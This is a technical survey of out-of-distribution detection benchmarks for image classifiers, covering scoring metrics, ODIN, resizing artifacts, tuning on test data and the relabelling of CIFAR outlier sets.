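# Benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection in image classification, segmentation and object detection

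## How out-of-distribution detection is tested and scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input shows something outside the classes a model has learned. In computer vision the model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Pictures that belong to one of these classes are in-distribution (ID). *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. A good system rejects a selfie instead of labelling it as a dish, as an ordinary classifier would.

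The ordinary classifier has no other option. Its last layer produces one number per class, a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

These probabilities always sum to one over the K listed classes, so they leave no probability for "none of these". The exponential also turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. If nine of ten classes have equal logits and the tenth leads them by 2, its probability is 45%, and with a lead of 4, it is 86%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, and the predicted digit had an average probability of 91%.

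Hendrycks and Gimpel nevertheless used the largest of the K probabilities as a baseline score, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). It is a poor measure of confidence on its own, but it tends to be lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, and a detector needs only that difference. MSP is a post-hoc detector, meaning that anyone can compute it from a trained classifier without retraining.

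An OOD detector decides whether to reject an image by comparing its score with a threshold. In the rule given by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the score S rises with unfamiliarity, and the detector rejects the image as OOD if S(x) ≥ λ. Otherwise it accepts the image and keeps the classifier's prediction. With MSP, low scores lead to rejection instead. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) compared two classifiers with 1,000 classes each, and for both, the MSP threshold that accepted 95% of ID images was 38%. After a rejection, the system may call a human, move towards a safe state or give no prediction, depending on the application.

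### What a benchmark contains

Every benchmark for this task has a training set, whose classes define ID; a set of ID test images not used in training; a set of OOD test images; and a metric that compares the scores of the two test sets. In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to use one whole dataset as ID and take the OOD images from other datasets whose classes do not overlap with it. Many benchmarks also divide the OOD images into near-OOD and far-OOD by how closely they resemble the training classes.

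Bitterwolf and colleagues state the recipe's assumption that an image is OOD only if it contains no object from any training class, even in the background. But the recipe checks labels rather than image contents, and a photograph labeled "sky" may well contain an airplane.

Many detectors have adjustable settings. Some earlier researchers tuned these on the test images, which inflates the results, so Zhang and colleagues set aside validation images with OOD classes that do not appear in the test set.

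The same few datasets supply most of the training sets:

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of only 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton took the images from a larger collection called 80 Million Tiny Images.
- CIFAR-100 comes from the same makers and the same collection and has the same size, but with 100 classes of 600 images each. It shares no class with CIFAR-10, which is why either one often serves as the OOD test for the other.
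- WordNet is a database of English words, and contains no images. It groups synonyms into sets called synsets and arranges the synsets in a hierarchy, from general terms down to specific ones. ImageNet's makers used synsets as classes: they searched the web for pictures with each synset's keywords, and people then checked that the pictures fitted the definition.
- ImageNet-21k is the full result, with more than 14 million images in almost 22,000 classes. As *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) notes, its labels are not mutually exclusive. It has classes at several levels of the hierarchy, so one picture of a dachshund can fit a narrow class and a broader one above it.
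- ImageNet-1k is the 1,000-class subset on which most large classifiers train, with about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Benchmark makers usually take their ID test images from the validation part.

ImageNet-21k is not a reliable source of OOD images for an ImageNet-1k classifier, even though some 20,000 of its classes are not on the classifier's list. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that a class in the larger set can be an ancestor or descendant of a class in the smaller one in the ImageNet hierarchy, so images with different labels can still have the same content.

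An image can be out of distribution through semantic shift, where it shows something that belongs to no training class, or covariate shift, where the class is familiar but its appearance differs. For a classifier trained on daylight photographs of dogs, cats and horses, a bicycle in daylight is an example of semantic shift, and a dog at night is an example of covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes, so an image such as a bicycle at night can shift along both at once.

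Most work on OOD detection is about semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues hold that a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog, so a detector that rejects the image has made a mistake. But Yang, Zhou and colleagues make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a model should perhaps reject any input that differs from its training data in any way.

Open-set recognition and anomaly detection use much the same methods as OOD detection. In open-set recognition, a model must reject unknown classes and classify the known ones accurately. In practice it differs from OOD detection in its benchmarks, which usually split a single dataset by class (for example, training on six CIFAR-10 classes and treating the other four as unknown). Anomaly detection treats all normal data as one group and does not use class labels. Its best-known image benchmark, MVTec-AD, has defect-free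 factory products for training and includes scratched or contaminated ones in the test images, so only the product's condition changes. Road-scene researchers, however, use "anomaly" for an object outside the training classes, which classification researchers call OOD.

### The metrics

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 ID images and 200 OOD images, and a threshold accepts 950 of the ID images and 60 of the OOD images.

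FPR@95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. For image classifiers, it usually means the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. Here it is 60 out of 200, or 30%. Some papers report the complement, 70%, as TNR@95.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance across all thresholds instead of at a single one. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID image scores as more familiar than a random OOD image. Chance is 50% and perfect ranking is 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale on which anything above 90% is "excellent", but they called that interpretation debatable and imprecise.

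The counts in the example don't determine AUROC. The 1,000 ID images and 200 OOD images form 1,000 × 200 = 200,000 pairs. In 950 × 140 = 133,000 of them, the detector accepts the ID image and rejects the OOD one, so their order is right. In 50 × 60 = 3,000 it does the reverse, so their order is wrong. In the remaining 64,000 pairs, both images fall on the same side of the threshold, so their order is unknown. An FPR@95 of 30% is therefore compatible with any AUROC between 66.5% and 98.5%, which is a good reason to report both.

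AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of images labeled positive that really are positive, and recall is the share of all positive images that the detector finds. The chance level of AUPR is the share of positives in the test set, so the value means little unless the reader knows which class is positive and how many images each class has. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a digit classifier against a pool of five OOD sources, AUPR was 76% with ID as the positive class, where chance was 20%, and 98% with OOD as the positive class, where chance was 80%. AUROC was 91% in both cases, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores doesn't change which pairs of ID and OOD images are ranked correctly.

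FPR@95 depends on which class is treated as positive. In semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel, researchers who look for unknown objects count the anomalous pixels as positive. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) and *Detecting Anomalies in Semantic Segmentation with Prototypes* (2021) both follow this convention, and the first also uses component-level metrics, which score connected regions instead of pixels. Under this convention, FPR@95 is the share of normal pixels flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. To apply it to the example, we would set a threshold that rejects 190 of the 200 OOD images and count the ID images it also rejects. That count cannot be calculated from the 60 accepted images.

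The value of FPR@95 depends on whether in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD) images count as positive. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) simulated a detector that scored 46% under one convention and 80% under the other. They also found that, even within image classification, some researchers count ID as positive, others count OOD, and a few do not specify. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, count OOD as positive. So does *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks for medical images, although its definition of FPR@95 uses the ID data to set the threshold. Software libraries also differ, with the metrics code of pytorch-ood labelling OOD images as positive and that of detectors labelling ID images as positive. Before comparing two FPR@95 values, a reader has to check whether the 95% in each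 refers to ID or OOD images.

### Base rates and thresholds in use

In the example, one test image in six is OOD. The detector rejects 190 images, of which 140, or about 74%, are OOD. If only 1 image in 100 were OOD, the same detector at the same threshold would have a much lower share of correct rejections. Out of 10,000 images, it would reject 5% of the 9,900 ID images, or 495, and 70 of the 100 OOD images. Only 70 of the 565 rejected images, or 12.4%, would be OOD.

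For any share q of OOD inputs, the fraction of correct alarms is

0.70 × q / (0.70 × q + 0.05 × (1 − q))

and it reaches one half only when q is one in fifteen. Neither FPR@95 nor AUROC changes with q, since each compares the two groups without regard to their sizes. AUPR does change, but the q in it is the one that the benchmark's makers happened to create when they chose how many images to include.

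The detector has still cut the share of OOD inputs among those it accepts from 1% to about 0.3%. Whether 12.4% is acceptable depends on what the system does after an alarm. The 495 false alarms hardly matter if each one makes the system skip a photograph in an album, but they matter a great deal if each one stops a car.

The metrics also don't determine which threshold to use. AUROC and AUPR summarise performance across all thresholds. The usual classification version of FPR@95 uses a threshold that an engineer can find before deployment, because it depends only on ID images, but the segmentation version needs labelled anomalies. Even in classification, 95% is an arbitrary choice, and the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs only while they look like the ID test images. If known objects score as less familiar at night, the same threshold will reject more than 5% of them.

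Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured how much the choice of threshold can affect results. They applied ODIN, a post-hoc detector that rescales the logits and slightly alters the input before computing the MSP, to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The OOD images were photographs of house numbers from SVHN. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, ODIN missed 51% of the SVHN images. They then used CIFAR-100 to set the threshold, choosing the point where ODIN rejected the same share of CIFAR-10 images as it accepted of CIFAR-100 images. With this threshold, ODIN missed only 17% of the SVHN images but rejected nearly 20% of the CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC was 89.9% in both cases.

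The same authors proposed a metric to expose this sensitivity, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which requires scores between 0 and 1. AUTC is the average of the areas under two curves, which plot the share of ID images wrongly rejected and the share of OOD images wrongly accepted against the threshold. Lower is better. Two of their simulated detectors both had a perfect AUROC of 100%, but their AUTC values were 5% and 43%. The second detector's ID and OOD scores nearly touched, so a small error in the threshold would have caused many mistakes. A weakness of AUTC, which they acknowledge, is that rescaling the scores changes it even if the images stay in the same order and the detector could therefore still make all the same decisions.

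Their other proposal, which needs no new metric, is to use the same threshold for every OOD dataset in the benchmark. The threshold can be chosen from the ID data or from a validation set of OOD images not used in the final test. With a threshold set from the ID data, ODIN missed 4% of the images in Tiny ImageNet, a small-image version of ImageNet, but 51% of those in SVHN.

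## The first test sets for CIFAR classifiers and their defects, 2017–2020

When Hendrycks and Gimpel wanted to test the MSP, no standard collection of OOD images existed. Earlier work on anomaly detection for deep classifiers had often used low-quality or proprietary data, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Hendrycks and Gimpel used datasets built for other purposes. Their classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had to reject images of random noise and photographs from SUN, which covers 397 kinds of scene. Their digit classifier, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, had to reject handwritten characters (Omniglot), typeface characters (notMNIST) and black-and-white CIFAR-10 images.

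The MSP reached an AUROC of 95% for CIFAR-10 against SUN and 91% for CIFAR-100 against SUN. For the digit classifier, it reached 96% on Omniglot and 95% on the black-and-white photographs, but only 85% on notMNIST.

This was a sensible way to start, since it needed no new labelling and anyone could repeat it. Researchers at the time were also asking only whether a classifier's probabilities carry any usable signal about unfamiliar inputs, and a score of 95% from a network that had never trained on an OOD image clearly showed that they do. Hendrycks and Gimpel didn't intend their datasets to become standard. They advised later researchers to pick a variety of datasets and architectures, and said future evaluations didn't need to be tied to the exact ones in their paper.

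### ODIN and its downloadable files

The field settled on a fixed set of files anyway, and these came from the next paper. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN. To rescale the logits, it divides each of them by a "temperature" T before the softmax:

S(x; T) = max over k of exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

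T is usually 1,000. At that setting the probabilities are all nearly equal, and what is left in the score is mostly the average distance between the top logit and the others. ODIN also shifts each pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises this score:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x; T))

The shift tends to raise the score of familiar images more than that of unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between them.

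For OOD images, Liang and colleagues used the test sets of TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and LSUN, which has ten kinds of scene such as bedrooms and churches. Each test set has 10,000 images. They made two 32-by-32 versions of each set to match the size of CIFAR images, one by cutting a random patch from each image ("crop") and the other by shrinking the whole image ("resize"). They added 8,925 shrunken scene photographs from iSUN and two sets of random noise.

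With a DenseNet (a common type of image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN reduced FPR@95 from the MSP's 34.7% to 4.3% on cropped TinyImageNet, and from 33.6% to 3.8% on resized LSUN. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, it reduced FPR@95 from 83.3% to 44.0% on resized LSUN.

In the same paper, Liang and colleagues also split CIFAR-100 at random into 80 classes for training and 20 for use as OOD, so that both sets came from the same collection. The MSP did about equally badly on the 20 held-out classes (an FPR@95 of 84.1%) and on resized LSUN (84.9%). ODIN cut the FPR@95 to 45.9% on LSUN, but only to 81.1% on the held-out classes. Liang and colleagues wrote that detection becomes extremely hard when the two sets are so alike. Similarity is surely part of the explanation, but most of ODIN's advantage appeared only when the OOD images came from a different dataset.

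Other groups soon began using the files. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) used the same sets, and *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (2019) combined the resized ones with SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs.

### Traces of resizing

How a photograph looks after shrinking depends on the method the software uses. When an image is reduced from 256 pixels across to 32, each new pixel replaces an 8-by-8 block of 64 old ones. The crudest method, nearest-neighbour interpolation, copies one pixel from each block and discards the other 63. Fine stripes may then turn into a solid colour or into broad bands that were never in the scene, depending on where the copied pixels fall. This distortion, called aliasing, arises when software shrinks an image without first filtering out the finest detail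 (Arslan, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2025, *Uniform Resampling vs. Image Blur*).

Bilinear interpolation can have the same fault. It blends neighbouring pixels, but if it blends only the nearest four, it still leaves out 60 of the 64. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) shows that bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos filters all produce aliasing whenever the software does not widen the filter in proportion to the reduction.

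CIFAR images needed no shrinking, so only the OOD images went through ODIN's resizing. Any trace it left was therefore a label saying "OOD".

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, noticed that the resized images looked noisy and checked whether the noise alone gave them away. They added up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels in each image, a quantity called total variation (TV), and scored the image by its distance from the training average:

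score(x) = | TV(x) − average TV of the training images |

This score uses no neural network and does not measure what an image shows. With CIFAR-10 as ID, it reached an AUROC of 95.7% on resized LSUN and 90.5% on resized TinyImageNet, compared with 90.7% and 88.3% for the MSP of an ordinary classifier in the same paper.

They then built replacements, LSUN (FIX) and ImageNet (FIX), using PyTorch's standard resizing function. LSUN (FIX) has 1,000 random images from each of the ten scene classes. ImageNet (FIX) has 10,000 images from ImageNet-30, a 30-class subset of ImageNet, excluding the classes airliner, ambulance, parking meter and schooner, which overlap with CIFAR-10. Liang and colleagues had used all 200 TinyImageNet classes, and researchers later took up overlap in meaning as a separate problem. The smoothness score's performance fell to about chance on the new sets.

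The table gives AUROC in percent, with CIFAR-10 as the ID set. Every row except the first uses a ResNet-18, a small standard network. The third detector learns without class labels, by predicting how an image has been rotated and shifted. CSI, the paper's own detector, also learns without labels here. It trains a network to place altered copies of one photograph close together while keeping rotated copies apart.

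| Detector | LSUN resized | LSUN (FIX) | ImageNet resized | ImageNet (FIX) | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness score | 95.7 | 44.1 | 90.5 | 52.8 | 85.9 | 52.1 |
| MSP, trained with labels | 90.7 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 87.4 | 88.6 | 85.8 |
| Rotation and shift prediction | 92.8 | 81.6 | 94.2 | 86.7 | 97.8 | 82.3 |
| CSI, trained without labels | 97.5 | 90.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 | 99.8 | 89.2 |

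The scores fell by different amounts. The MSP lost about 3 points on LSUN and 1 on ImageNet, so most of its success on the old files had little to do with the artifacts. Rotation and shift prediction lost 11 points on LSUN and more than 7 on ImageNet. The artifacts had reversed the order of the two detectors on both datasets, since rotation and shift prediction beat the MSP on the old files but scored below it on the new ones.

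The ImageNet comparison isolates the effect of resizing less well than the LSUN one, because ImageNet (FIX) differs from the old set in its classes as well as its resizing. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) provides better evidence that the resizing method matters. It shrank the original LSUN images with several kinds of interpolation. The nearest-neighbour version looked most like ODIN's file, and existing detectors had unusually low false positive rates on it.

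Resizing artifacts can't account for all of ODIN's gains, because ODIN also did very well on the cropped sets, which involved no shrinking. Liang and colleagues had measured the statistical distance between each set and CIFAR-100, and found the crops much farther away (0.41 and 0.43) than the resized images (0.09 and 0.12). They attributed the difference to the crops showing only a small piece of a scene. By that measure the resized images looked like the harder and more natural test, which may help explain why no one remarked on their noise for so long.

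The correction spread slowly. *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2021) repeated the warning and described the FIX sets, but *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) still used ODIN's resized files.

Even a good resizing function can leave cues to an image's source in other datasets. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) shrank photographs from large web collections to 224 by 224 pixels, enlarged them again and subtracted the originals, which left only the distortions from resizing. Three types of network, trained to identify which collection a photograph came from, did so with 88% to 89% accuracy from these distortions and 84% to 87% from the photographs themselves. OOD detectors are not trained for this task, so the result shows that a cue exists but not that detectors use it.

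### House numbers and simple image statistics

The smoothness score reached 85.9% on SVHN, even though these papers report no faulty resizing of its images. House numbers differ from CIFAR's animals and vehicles in how much neighbouring pixels vary, and a detector can use this difference without recognising what the images show.

The same difference also caused problems for generative models. Such a model estimates how probable an image is under the training data, and detection relies on unfamiliar images receiving a low likelihood. In the results that Tack and colleagues collected from earlier papers, PixelCNN++ and Glow, both trained on CIFAR-10, each had an AUROC of 8.3% on SVHN. This is far worse than guessing, because in about 92 of 100 pairs the model gave the house number a higher likelihood than the CIFAR image. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) concludes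 that the models it tested seemed to capture low-level statistics instead of content.

Other researchers corrected this by adjusting the likelihood for each image's complexity. For PixelCNN++, the correction raised the SVHN result from 8.3% to 92.9%. On CIFAR-100, whose images come from the same source as CIFAR-10's, the result rose only from 52.6% to 53.5%, still close to chance. Judged on SVHN alone, the detector would have seemed much better, although it had hardly improved at detecting new kinds of object.

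The digit benchmarks are open to the same doubt because very simple methods do well on them. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and rejected images by their reconstruction error. This was nearly perfect with MNIST as the ID set. On small, simple images in general, comparing raw pixels with those of the nearest training images worked at least as well as the more elaborate detectors.

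None of this proves that a given detector relies on simple statistics. The MSP scored 88.6% on SVHN and 85.8% on CIFAR-100, where the smoothness score is useless, so it must also use other information. A high score on SVHN or resized LSUN does show that the detector separates those two sources by some means. That can be enough in practice, for example if the concern is that someone will connect the wrong camera to a classifier. A low score is informative whatever the cause, because a detector that rates house numbers as more familiar than its own test images is unsafe to use, however well it does on other test sets.

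### Tuning on the images to be detected

Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's two settings, the temperature T and the perturbation size ε, separately for each OOD set. They held out 1,000 of its images, tried all 210 combinations of ten temperatures and 21 values of ε, kept the one with the lowest FPR@95, and tested on the remaining images. The detector had therefore been tuned on images from the same dataset it was tested on. As *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out, the benchmark used a separately chosen ε for each OOD dataset, while a deployed system needs one value that works for inputs nobody has sampled.

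Liang and colleagues anticipated the objection. They tuned on one set, tested on the others, and concluded that the choice of tuning set seemed unimportant. Their results mostly support this. With the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, FPR@95 on resized TinyImageNet was 7.5% whether they tuned on that set, on resized LSUN or on random noise. The exception was cropped LSUN, where the best ε was zero. Tuning on it raised FPR@95 to 14.9%, still far below the MSP's 40.7%.

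But this check covered only the sets on which ODIN already did well. The best settings for the DenseNet were T = 1 and an ε of 0.0002 on the 20 held-out CIFAR classes, which is close to the plain MSP, and T = 1,000 and an ε ten times as large on resized LSUN. Researchers measured the gain from such tuning more directly in 2026.

Shafaei and colleagues designed OD-test to remove the advantage altogether. It uses three datasets. The detector learns the ID classes from the first, the second supplies OOD images for choosing its settings and threshold, and the third supplies OOD images for the test. They rotated seven image datasets and two kinds of noise through these roles, which gave 308 combinations for each method and more than 10,000 experiments in total. They measured accuracy with equal weight on ID and OOD images, so guessing gives 50%.

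The clearest example is a network trained directly to separate the first dataset from the second. It was almost always right on new images from those two datasets, but its average accuracy on the third was 68%, because it had learned to recognise only one kind of out-of-distribution image. In general, the more freedom a method had to adapt to the tuning images, the more the usual two-dataset test overestimated its performance.

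ODIN, which has only two settings and a threshold to adjust, did better than that. It was the best method on the larger and more varied image datasets, but the methods' averages there ranged from 60% to 78%. These figures are not directly comparable with the AUROC values above, because OD-test also penalises a threshold that does not transfer from one OOD set to another. ODIN's own evaluation avoided that risk by always setting the threshold to accept 95% of ID images.

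Some of OD-test's results were also unexpected. Averaged over all combinations, comparing an image pixel by pixel with its single nearest training image was more accurate than thresholding the MSP or using an ensemble of five networks, which takes far more computation to train. Three of the detectors, including the MSP and ODIN, worked better with VGG, an older type of network, than with ResNet, even though ResNet classified images more accurately.

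## CIFAR test sets sorted by what the image shows, 2020–2021

The labels in these test sets had a fault that better resizing and stricter tuning could not fix. TinyImageNet has photographs of golden retrievers and Chihuahuas, and CIFAR-10 has a dog class, so a CIFAR-10 classifier that accepts a retriever and labels it a dog is correct. The older benchmarks counted this as an error because they labelled every TinyImageNet image OOD. To get a perfect score, a detector had to separate CIFAR's dogs from TinyImageNet's, which it could do only through differences in how the makers of the two collections had chosen and prepared their images.

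### The case for held-out classes

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, objected that a test built from whole other datasets has no clear goal, because pictures can differ in countless ways and which differences matter depends on the task. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a room classifier, but for an object classifier it is a picture of a bed, and a model that becomes less sure of the bed because of the kitchen is biased. They concluded that in object recognition a detector should flag only semantic shift, whereas detectors also scored better on the existing benchmarks for flagging covariate shift. Researchers still disagree about how far this principle should go when a known object appears in a very different style.

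One detector, built to show how easy some of these tests were, uses no information about objects. It fits a mixture of three Gaussians to the pixel values of each colour channel in CIFAR-10 and scores an image by how probable its pixels are. Its average precision, a standard way to calculate AUPR, was 99.0% on ODIN's resized TinyImageNet and 99.8% on resized LSUN. It did badly only on cropped LSUN, at 58.1%. Most of those crops are patches of nearly uniform colour, so a score based on the amount of edge in the image reached about 87.5% there.

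They instead split a single dataset by class, as in open-set recognition, so that the ID and OOD images share a source. For CIFAR-10, they trained classifiers on nine classes and used the tenth as OOD, holding out each class in turn. One test image in ten is OOD, so chance is 10%.

On this test the pixel detector fell to 11.2%. The MSP averaged 34.9% and ODIN 36.6%, with ODIN's settings fixed in advance instead of tuned on the unknown class. Scores varied widely between classes. The MSP reached 49.1% when deer were the unknown class but only 14.1% when automobiles were, presumably because the classifier still had a class for trucks. The classifiers were about 96% accurate on their known classes in both cases.

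Ahmed and Courville had practical uses in mind, such as a website that identifies species from photographs and should ask an expert about a new species. They added harder tests with closely related classes from ImageNet: 12 hounds, 10 kinds of car, 9 snakes, 6 spiders and 6 fungi. With one species held out at a time, the MSP averaged 21.2% on spiders and did much better on fungi, at 42.6%. Chance was 16.7% for both.

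They also found that training a CIFAR-10 classifier to predict an image's rotation alongside its usual task raised average precision from 34.9% to 40.2% and accuracy from 96.0% to 96.8%. Hiding a square near the centre of each training image raised accuracy slightly but lowered detection performance by half a point. They took this as a warning that accuracy can improve without a better grasp of objects. The warning is reasonable, but the drop in detection was smaller than the variation between training runs.

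Holding out classes doesn't remove every shortcut. Race cars usually appear on race tracks, and people tend to photograph ringneck snakes in their hands, so a detector can still react to the setting. Ahmed and Courville recommended holding out each class in turn because a single fixed split might favour one such cue. This requires training a separate classifier for each held-out class, which is manageable for ten classes but not for a thousand. It also rules out testing a detector on a classifier already trained on all the classes.

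### Relabelling the old test sets

In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) kept the familiar datasets but changed the labels. They built one benchmark for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100, each with six sources of outside images, and sorted these images in two steps.

The sorting began with whole classes. If a class in an outside dataset matched a CIFAR class, all its images counted as in-distribution (ID). Six TinyImageNet dog breeds, including the German shepherd and the standard poodle, matched CIFAR-10's dog class, and the tabby, Persian and Egyptian cats matched its cat class. The remaining classes were then searched for individual images that showed a CIFAR object under an unrelated label, such as a dog sitting in a bucket.

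| Source of the outside images | Images | Became ID for CIFAR-10 | Became ID for CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture (close-ups of surfaces) | 5,640 | 0 | 0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 26,032 | 0 | 0 |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet (objects) | 10,000 | 1,207 | 2,502 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 10,000 | 2 | 2,429 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 36,500 | 1,305 | 2,727 |

About 12% of the TinyImageNet images had therefore been mislabeled for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and 25% for a CIFAR-100 classifier. LSUN's overlap also depends on the training classes. Its bedrooms and dining rooms contain almost nothing that CIFAR-10 covers, but CIFAR-100 has classes for beds, chairs and tables.

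Relabelling affects FPR@95 both by removing images from the OOD set and by adding them to the ID set, which determines the threshold. Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 images from other datasets, 120 of which show dogs or cats. One detector responds mostly to what an image shows, and another responds mostly to which dataset it came from.

| Invented example | Responds to content | Responds to source |
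|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images accepted, of 1,000 | 950 | 950 |
| Outside dogs and cats accepted, of 120 | 100 | 12 |
| Other outside images accepted, of 880 | 200 | 88 |
| **FPR@95 with the old labels** | **300 / 1,000 = 30%** | **100 / 1,000 = 10%** |
| ID images accepted at the same threshold after relabelling, of 1,120 | 1,050 (93.8%) | 962 (85.9%) |
| Other outside images accepted once the threshold admits 95% of ID images (1,064) | 218 | 358 |
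| **FPR@95 with the new labels** | **218 / 880 = 25%** | **358 / 880 = 41%** |

With the old labels, the detector that responds to source looks three times as good as the one that responds to content. After relabelling, the source detector has to accept 102 more ID images to reach 95%, most of them dogs and cats that it scores as unfamiliar. This requires a looser threshold, which also lets in 270 more of the remaining OOD images. The content detector has to accept only 14 more ID images, and its FPR@95 falls.

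### How the scores changed

Yang and colleagues also changed how they resized the images, replacing nearest-neighbour interpolation, with its telltale grain, by bilinear interpolation. And they switched from TinyImageNet's test images to its validation images, whose labels are available. They recorded FPR@95 after each change, with CIFAR-10 as ID:

| TinyImageNet images used | ODIN | Energy | MCD | UDG |
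|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images, nearest-neighbour, all OOD | 0.46 | 1.56 | 0.01 | 12.3 |
| Validation images, nearest-neighbour, all OOD | 14.3 | 22.8 | 59.1 | 18.3 |
| Validation images, bilinear, all OOD | 49.9 | 45.6 | 61.5 | 43.7 |
| Validation images, bilinear, relabelled | 55.0 | 50.6 | 68.6 | 48.3 |

The energy detector scores an image by log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)), which is high when at least one logit z_i is high. MCD trains two classifiers to disagree about extra images that it treats as OOD. UDG, the paper's own detector, also trains on extra images.

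The order of the four detectors reversed completely. MCD went from almost no errors to the most, and UDG from the most to the fewest. Relabelling caused the similar reversal in the invented example, but not this one. The order had already reversed in the third row, where every TinyImageNet image still counted as OOD. Relabelling then raised FPR@95 by 5 to 7 points for every detector and changed AUROC by at most half a point.

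The results strongly support the paper's claim that these detectors were reacting to low-level differences between datasets. They give less support to the idea that wrong labels produced the near-perfect scores. MCD's error rate rose by 59 points just because the test used different images of the same 200 classes, which suggests that MCD had learned some property of particular image files. Yang and colleagues also concluded that it had overfitted to its extra training images.

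Their figures also give reason to doubt the relabelling. They describe the difference in appearance between CIFAR's dogs and TinyImageNet's as negligible, but an ordinary ResNet-18 classified 95.02% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 92.54% when the 1,207 relabelled images were added. The number of correct answers rose from 9,502 to about 10,371, so the network classified about 869 of the added images correctly, or 72%, which is much less accurate than on CIFAR's own images of the same kinds of object. A detector that assigned the added images low confidence was therefore sometimes right, since the classifier got more than a quarter of them wrong.

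Across all six sources, the ranking also depended on the metric. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN had a lower average FPR@95 than the MSP (52.0% against 58.3%) but a much lower AUROC (82.0% against 89.3%). UDG was best on both, with 36.2% and 93.8%. For CIFAR-100, its lead over the MSP in AUROC was smaller, at 79.6% against 78.2%.

UDG had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on unlabelled TinyImageNet images, and TinyImageNet is also one of the six test sources. It builds on outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to spread its probability evenly over all classes on extra images. Here those images include dogs and cats, so plain outlier exposure also lowers the classifier's confidence on CIFAR-10 dogs, and CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 94.9% to 91.9%. To limit this loss, UDG sorts all training images into 1,000 groups by similarity. When labelled images of one CIFAR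 class make up more than 80% of a group, UDG adds the group's unlabelled images to that class. Only the remaining unlabelled images serve as outliers. This raised accuracy to 92.9%.

The benchmark's name has since come to cover this training problem too. In *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) define the task as learning from labelled ID images and an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD images. They argue that earlier methods let too many wrongly sorted images into training, and their own method discards images whose sorting is uncertain.

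### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100

Yang and colleagues treated the classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as disjoint, so their table of relabelled images has zeros for the other CIFAR dataset. By then, the pair had become the usual near-OOD test for small images. The two datasets share a source, so simple image statistics do little to distinguish them. Their classes are also related, since both include many mammals and vehicles.

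Some of these classes are so closely related that the OOD label is doubtful. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) examines the CIFAR-10 images that a CIFAR-100 classifier scored as most in-distribution. CIFAR-10's "truck" and CIFAR-100's "pickup truck" contain very similar vehicles, and many of CIFAR-10's automobiles are vans, which are labelled "bus" in CIFAR-100. A few images are mislabelled in CIFAR-10, including a fox labelled as a cat and a kangaroo labelled as a deer.

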